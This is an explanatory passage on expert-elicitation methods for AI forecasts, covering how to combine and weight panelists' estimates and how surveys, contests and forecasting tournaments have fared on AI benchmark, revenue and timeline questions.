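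Panelists don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to choose emerging issues, with anonymous scores in both rounds and no attempt at consensus, to avoid peer pressure. Hanea and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which people who revised their estimates after discussion often became more accurate, more informative or both. An organizer should still ask why each panelist changed an estimate, since someone who does so only to be closer to the group adds no information.

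### Turning five estimates into one

Suppose the five panelists' final estimates for the bug-report question are 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 98%. The median is 75% and the mean is 76.6%.

A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1.5, 2.33, 3, 4 and 49. Their product is 2,058, and its fifth root is about 4.6. Odds of 4.6 correspond to a probability of 4.6/(1 + 4.6), or 82.1%.

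The organizer can also extremize the result, meaning push it further from 50%. The argument is that each panelist has only part of the evidence and is right to be cautious, but the group has more evidence and can be more confident. The organizer can do this by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 4.6 (82.1%) become about 9.9 (90.8%).

| Rule | Without extremizing | With a power of 1.5 |
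|---|---|---|
| Median | 75% | 84% |
| Mean | 77% | 86% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 82% | 91% |

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to estimates near 0% and 100%. If the most confident panelist says 99.9% instead of 98%, the geometric mean rises from 82% to 89%, while the ordinary mean rises by less than half a point and the median stays the same. This sensitivity is useful if the panelist has already seen the new agent do the work, but harmful if he is careless with numbers. The median has the opposite weakness, because it hardly responds to a lone panelist who is right.

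Extremizing is riskier. Hanea and colleagues used a different formula and tuned it on questions whose answers they already knew. Their setting for one set of questions would turn this panel's mean of 77% into 98%. An organizer with no settled questions can't tune the formula. If all five panelists have read the same METR post, they also have less separate evidence than the case for extremizing depends on. It is safer not to extremize until the panel has a track record.

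Hanea and colleagues compared many rules for combining estimates, using predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate and about political, economic and military questions. Most rules performed about equally well, though most did better than the simple mean or median. LEAP uses medians for most of its results. Which rule an organizer chooses probably matters less than choosing it before seeing the estimates, since an organizer who waits can choose anything from 75% to 91% in this example.

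*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes combining experts' estimates of quantities and dates by averaging their lower, best and upper values, or by pooling their whole distributions. Suppose one expert expects a milestone between 2028 and 2030 and another between 2040 and 2042. Averaging the bounds gives 2034 to 2036, a narrow range in which neither expert expects it to happen. The evidence on which approach is more accurate is mixed, but pooling keeps both ranges and so shows the disagreement.

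### Giving better forecasters more weight

Cooke's model gives each expert a weight based on seed questions, whose answers the organizer knows and the experts don't. In the usual version, experts state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If they are well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below their lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above their highest figure. The weight is

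weight = calibration score × information score, or 0 if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those percentages at least as badly by chance. The information score rises as the expert's ranges narrow relative to a wide default range.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.83. Multiplying that by her information score of 1.2 gives a weight of about 1. The second expert's ranges are much narrower, which gives him an information score of 2.5, but they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the answers. Six of the ten answers fall outside his 90% range, so his calibration score is about 0.002. With a cut-off of 0.05, his weight is zero. The organizer then rescales the remaining weights so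 that they add up to 1.

AI researchers will already know the answers to many recently settled AI questions, so these make poor seeds. Asking for the best SWE-bench Verified score of February 2026, for example, would mostly test their memory. An organizer can create better seeds by running a new model on the failed tasks that practitioners have saved and asking the panel how many the model now solves. Nobody can look up the answer, and the seeds closely resemble the real question, but ten seeds about the same model aren't independent. Questions that will settle during the study also work, according to Hanea and colleagues.

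Hanea and colleagues report that performance weighting produced more accurate, better calibrated and more informative combined forecasts than equal weighting in cross-validation studies, which set the weights on some seed questions and test them on others. But all of this evidence comes from forecasts of quantities, such as a future price. Yes-or-no questions require many more seed questions because each outcome gives so little information, which is also why a practitioner needs 37 predictions to show a 70% hit rate. Performance weights are therefore easier to defend when a panel forecasts a quantity, such as a score, than when it forecasts whether an event will happen.

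Weighting also assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real one, which may not be resolved for years. In a small panel, a strict cut-off can leave only one or two people whose estimates count, and it may exclude the only person who knows the job. Publishing the equal-weight result alongside the weighted one lets readers see how much the weights change the forecast.

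### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how much answers can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey team asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a question about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

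Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date for occupations as including economic deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents may have ignored that instruction, and Grace and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. The gap persisted in the late-2024 survey, for which Portfolio gives dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

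Even with the same definition, the answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect from 2019, when asking for a year produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for a probability.

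Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving the two formats equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between the answers of two groups who were asked in different formats. An organizer can give each format to half the panel and publish both results. With five panelists the halves are too small to compare, but each person can answer in both formats and explain any contradiction between their answers.

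Splitting a question can also help. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then for economic forecasts under each scenario. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, even if regulation or habit delayed its use. Splitting the question let them separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Disagreement about the effects explained most of the experts' differences over the long-run economy.

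### Publishing the spread

A single number doesn't show whether panelists agree or how sure each of them is. For the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18% and three ranges. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts fell between 9% and 30%. The typical expert's own middle range, from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th, was 9% to 28%. Pooling all the experts' distributions gave a middle range of 7.3% to 34.6%.

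They also divide the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

The first part accounted for 53% of the variance on this question and the second for 47%. Another discussion might be worthwhile if all the variance were between experts, but if it were all within each expert's own forecast, the experts would already agree that the answer is unknown.

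The published result also has to match the question. LEAP's organizers asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts forecast 23% for rapid, and the first release reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

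*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the slow scenario included a household robot of a kind that forecasters on the platform Metaculus didn't expect until mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress than that had to choose "slow" anyway, so the results can't show how many expected hardly any.

### Three designs for AI questions

LEAP's organizers reweighted responses to correct for who responded. People at leading AI labs made up 18% of the initial invitation list but only 8% of respondents in the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents. Reweighting changed these shares to 16% and 12%, and the main results barely changed. This addresses selection but not conflicts of interest, and it doubles the weight of lab staff, who may have the most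 to gain from high expectations. Readers worried about that would want to see the results without lab staff.

To discourage careless answers, the institute pays experts about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions. Superforecasters spent 90 minutes for half the pay, so money is evidently not the main reason people take care. Accuracy prizes work best on questions that settle soon, but many of LEAP's questions won't settle until 2030 or 2040. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. The panel is due to continue for at least three years, so its organizers can repeat questions and see whether the same people change their minds.

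Conditional trees help an organizer decide what to ask. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which plausible earlier events would change each person's forecast, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecasts.

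The aim is to find questions with a high value of information, meaning that their answers are likely to change the forecast. Suppose an accountant gives a 40% chance that AI will reconcile her firm's accounts unchecked by 2030. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditor will accept unsigned reconciliations by 2027. Her forecast would rise to 75% if the auditor does and fall to 25% if not, so the average change is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 15, or 21 percentage points. A mathematics benchmark that would move her forecast by only a point or two is much less worth tracking. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure based on the same idea.

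By that measure, their questions settling by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, the ratings depend on what eight people said they would think after events that haven't happened. Many of the forecasts were also hurried, and the method took a great deal of work. The experts were all highly concerned about AI risk and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so differences between the groups could come from their prior opinions as much as from their expertise. A small team can still borrow the method by asking each panelist for one event that would change their mind.

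METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in a 2025 pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

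The panelists then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. The medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Both groups thought that beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would reveal little, since many already expected it by 2027. This suggests that a test of month-long research would do more to settle the dispute.

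The organizers invited experts who had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR acknowledges that the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. METR doesn't mention checking for conflicts of interest. Participants wrote out their reasons, which makes careless answers easier to spot, and the organizers compared the participants' forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. These are weak seed questions, because knowing general facts is a different skill from forecasting AI research.

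The written reasons also showed that some panelists were imagining different futures, even though the organizers had defined the event carefully. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the medians of 20% and 8%, which come from 18 people. METR itself calls some of the pilot's combined figures fragile, because individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

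## How expert panels have done on AI questions

A panel can follow a good procedure and still be wrong, so the track record of earlier panels matters. Few of their AI forecasts have resolved, and most of those covered only the next year or two.

### Early dates for human-level AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 of these predictions. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date twenty years away is close enough to make the work sound relevant, and the predictor may well have retired by then.

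Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) explains that they had read a column about how each person reached a prediction as if it recorded who was an expert, so they counted Ray Kurzweil and several others as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by profession. Researchers working on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, but the data are sparse and don't show which group was more accurate.

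### The milestone surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Levermore (2023) scored their median answers in February 2023. By his count, AI had reached 10 of the milestones, while the researchers had expected about 9 by then.

Levermore gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance, which implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.216. So the researchers were right about the overall pace, but their dates for particular milestones added little accuracy. Levermore's method rounds their probabilities down, which may hide some skill. Four of the eight milestones they gave at least an even chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more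 slowly in games and robotics.

Other judges get different totals. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists 11 milestones as achieved, because he counts the high-school essay and Levermore doesn't. Alexander also counts human-level speech transcription as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey, but not when he scores the one that followed it. Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The milestones are hard to judge partly because the survey asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can't check that.

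AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, whose forecasts were much worse. Alexander, writing in 2023, counts nine milestones that AI reached before the median forecast date. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Even if all 32 milestones had had a 10% chance, only about three should have been reached by then.

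AI had already reached some of the milestones that the surveyed researchers placed in the future. They expected AI to play poker at championship level by 2027, but a program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something hard but possible, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift that this habit alone would produce. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of Levermore's analysis, concluded that the 2016 panel had been lucky. That seems largely right, since "about five years" was a good answer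 for many tasks in 2016 but a bad one in 2022.

The surveys' forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task has also moved earlier. Portfolio gives 2061 for the 2016 survey, 2059 for 2022, 2047 for 2023 and 2042 for late 2024. When a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, forecasters are probably reacting too little to each piece of news, though here the respondents also changed from survey to survey.

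### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes through the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best AI scores on four tests as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 68%. They also underestimated progress on a video test, but overestimated it on recognising images altered to fool the model.

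The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss therefore depended partly on the closing date. The result was still a surprise, because the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

Hypermind also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which made them look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

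Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and that he was somewhat too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had a month more information. Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons as well as his final numbers, he could see that he had forgotten an important factor, which was that future models would train on more data as well as being larger.

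Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had a more mixed record. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy and described by its author as unvetted, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Although the participants were mostly junior and expected fast progress, they still underestimated it on several questions.

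| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
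| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first three starting values include results from OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was open, so some participants worked from lower figures. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts.

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, but both outcomes are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks two other leading models might have scored higher. The FrontierMath score comes from a version that still included the 42% of problems Epoch later found faulty. If models failed all of those, a score of 40.7% means they solved about 70% of the sound ones. The forecasters may have underestimated AI's mathematical ability and got the right number because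 the test included faulty problems.

Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%, but the later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. On Cybench, many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, and some didn't look at the trend.

SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Epoch doubts that faulty tasks were the reason, because it estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, and the many models it has run have together solved 87% of the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit suggests a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the median forecast. That ceiling is possible despite the 87%, because a model trained on the answers can pass a faulty task.

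Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so that question could not be scored. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Many participants had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new biological threats, which may be right, but OpenAI's threshold also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training.

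The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase.

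Epoch suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks because they had better data to extrapolate. Benchmarks have past scores, while few comparable records exist for revenue, public concern or biological risk. Those outcomes depend on customers, voters and company policy as well as on what the models can do. A benchmark also has a maximum score, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate the result.

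The benchmark forecasts look more accurate than the revenue forecast partly because of the units. When benchmark scores are converted to odds, the outcome was 2.8 times the forecast on Cybench and 1.8 times on OSWorld. Revenue was 1.9 times its forecast. The case for calling the benchmark forecasts a success and the revenue forecast a failure therefore rests mostly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

### Results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

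According to Murphy and colleagues, most of the superforecasters on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a US government forecasting tournament. That is good evidence of skill on geopolitical questions, but the skill may not carry over to AI benchmarks.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the forecast, and was 94% by September 2026. Some of that later rise reflects the corrected problem set that Epoch introduced in June, but the 40% score came before the correction.

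The panel's forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming whose problems change over time. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Almost immediately after that survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the 2026 question can't resolve below that score.

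Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't name a problem set. A reader of the institute's post counted 15 hard problems in the third-quarter set, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If Todd's figure refers to the same set, it means eight problems were solved, but it could refer to another quarter's set. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, so the median expert was roughly predicting that AI would solve two.

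*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, that asked for forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The starting horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

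The experts' median implies the horizon would double about every seven months, METR's long-run trend. If it doubled every four months, the rate since 2024, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted 6 hours. The panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but extending the recent trend would have produced a forecast well above all three medians.

The groups differed much more on when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037, so superforecasters are not always the most sceptical group.

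LEAP's forecasts of economic use were also too low, but by smaller margins. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The organizers had given panelists a starting figure of 2% that was probably too low, which may explain some of the miss. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

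### Unsolved mathematics

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

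Mathematicians haven't yet validated that solution, and Todd says doing so could take several years. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The Economist article he links to attributes this claim to OpenAI, which says that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.

Some smaller results are better established. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, scored her own forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She reports that by mid-August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof checkers had verified them. In January she had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. She thinks AI has now beaten that forecast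 "in spirit", although several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves.

A strict judge would therefore leave the 2054 question unresolved until mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof or a comparable one. But a median 28 years away is hard to defend when AI is already settling open questions, even if they are minor. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

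### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that over the past 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, that the public also underestimated it, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and the error was small. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18.

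That rule is less favorable to company leaders than it sounds, because taking 18 months instead of the predicted six means taking three times as long. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that the leaders' incentives make their statements weak evidence. Their statements are also hard to score. The commenter recalled that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away. Those three years have passed, and whether he was right depends on what he meant.

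AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, is easier to check because it contains numbers. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Even so, the scenario's revenue figure of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026 was far below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion.

The timing of Todd's review favours his conclusion. He published it in October 2026, and several of the forecasts he discusses are for the end of that year. We can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as a score passes it, but we can't tell that one was too high until the deadline, so a fair count of both kinds of error has to wait until January. Todd acknowledges that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

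The choice of questions also affects panels' results, because panels like questions with a clear test and AI companies can train their models on such tasks. Cotra makes this point about her own list of tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. She finds that AI is well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics. It still can't organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she isn't sure it can manage a child's birthday party.

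Forecasters have also clearly overestimated some developments. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds by 2020, and it still hadn't when Alexander wrote. AI Digest's participants expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment by now. Raising those forecasts to correct for a general bias toward underestimation would have made them worse.

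Finally, the misses aren't independent. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Other panelists faced the same uncertainty, which affects forecasts of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue. If the errors on five such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, they contain about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or 1.3, independent errors.

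AI's help with AI research could be another shared cause. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If a single cause did push all these measures up, it could also fade, and forecasters who had raised all their numbers to make up for past misses would then be too high on all of them.

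## The methods compared on the same questions

We can't yet tell which of the four sources is best, because each has been tested on different questions, and any of them could look good just because its questions were easier. METR's developer trial tested estimates of time saved, Farmer and Lafond tested trends in technology costs, and most panels have answered questions about benchmarks and revenue.

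Suppose one forecaster answers questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening, and another answers questions about events with a 50% chance. If both state exactly the right probability, the first can expect a Brier score of 0.0475 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster who says 15% for all the 5% events can expect 0.0575. Lower scores are better, so the third forecaster looks more than four times as good as the second, even though the second stated the right probabilities and the third did not.

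### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest solution is to give everyone the same questions. For ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict events, Karger, Bastani and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to members of the public, expert forecasters and language models. When the questions differ, researchers can try to adjust the scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that ForecastBench now has to do this because its original superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common. Errors in estimating each question's difficulty make the adjusted scores less accurate.

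Everyone also has to forecast on the same date. Hadshar compared forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament with figures that Epoch AI had extrapolated from past trends. Epoch expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than Epoch's $60 million estimate for 2023. Epoch's model gave a median date for AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15% in a year of 2036 with Epoch's own figures and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures.

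Epoch released its model in May 2023 and used research that didn't exist when the tournament closed the previous October, so this is a less clear win for trend extrapolation than it looks. Some participants had also looked at the trend and decided it was ending. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and others pointed to budget cuts at technology companies and a shortage of text to train on. A fair test of the participants' judgement would compare their forecasts with a trend fitted only to data from before November 2022.

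The questions must also be worded the same way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that when the institute asked the public to give the risk of extinction as odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Finally, a comparison should match individuals with individuals and groups with groups. If a panel's median beats one engineer's guess, the panel may know more, or it may only have benefited from averaging.

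### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament meets most of these conditions. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some settle within about two years, and others not until 2050 or later. The 169 participants worked through four stages, which gave them time to exchange reasons and revise their forecasts. For quantities such as training costs, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

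Nobody can reward accurate forecasts about 2050 soon enough to motivate people today, so the institute tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, even so, superforecasters and experts hardly changed each other's minds about the long-run threats in four months of discussion.

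By mid-2025, 38 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in September 2025 and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The summary gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations. The last column below converts these into ranks, assuming that accuracy follows a bell curve.

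| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Equivalent rank |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 standard deviations | 57th percentile against 50th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 worse | 3rd percentile against 50th |
| Median of the participants' forecasts against individual participants | about 1 better | 84th percentile against 50th |

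Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That doesn't prove that the groups are equally good, because 38 questions can't reveal a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two average Brier scores, a researcher needs about

n = (2.8 × s/d)²

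questions, where s is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. The 2.8 is for a two-sided 5% test. If s is 0.15, a difference of 0.05 takes 71 questions and a difference of 0.02 takes 441. With 38 questions, the difference would have to be about 0.07, and that assumes the questions are independent.

The experts who stayed to the end may not have been typical of their fields either. A commenter on the institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another says about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The near tie is therefore a result about experts who were willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament.

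The institute also scored two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This is a disappointing result for four months of work by 169 people, since extending a trend in a spreadsheet takes minutes.

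The 38 questions favoured the rules, however, because many asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule is almost unbeatable on a rare event until the event happens, as Sempere's example of the 2% catastrophe shows.

Short-term accuracy was also little help in judging whose long-term views to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The next group of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

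### The tournament's AI questions

Both groups did badly on AI, and the superforecasters did worse. Three of the institute's four benchmark questions were about scores on MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt's contest also used, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

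| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% would have a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% would have a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the experts were less wrong but their forecast was still poor.

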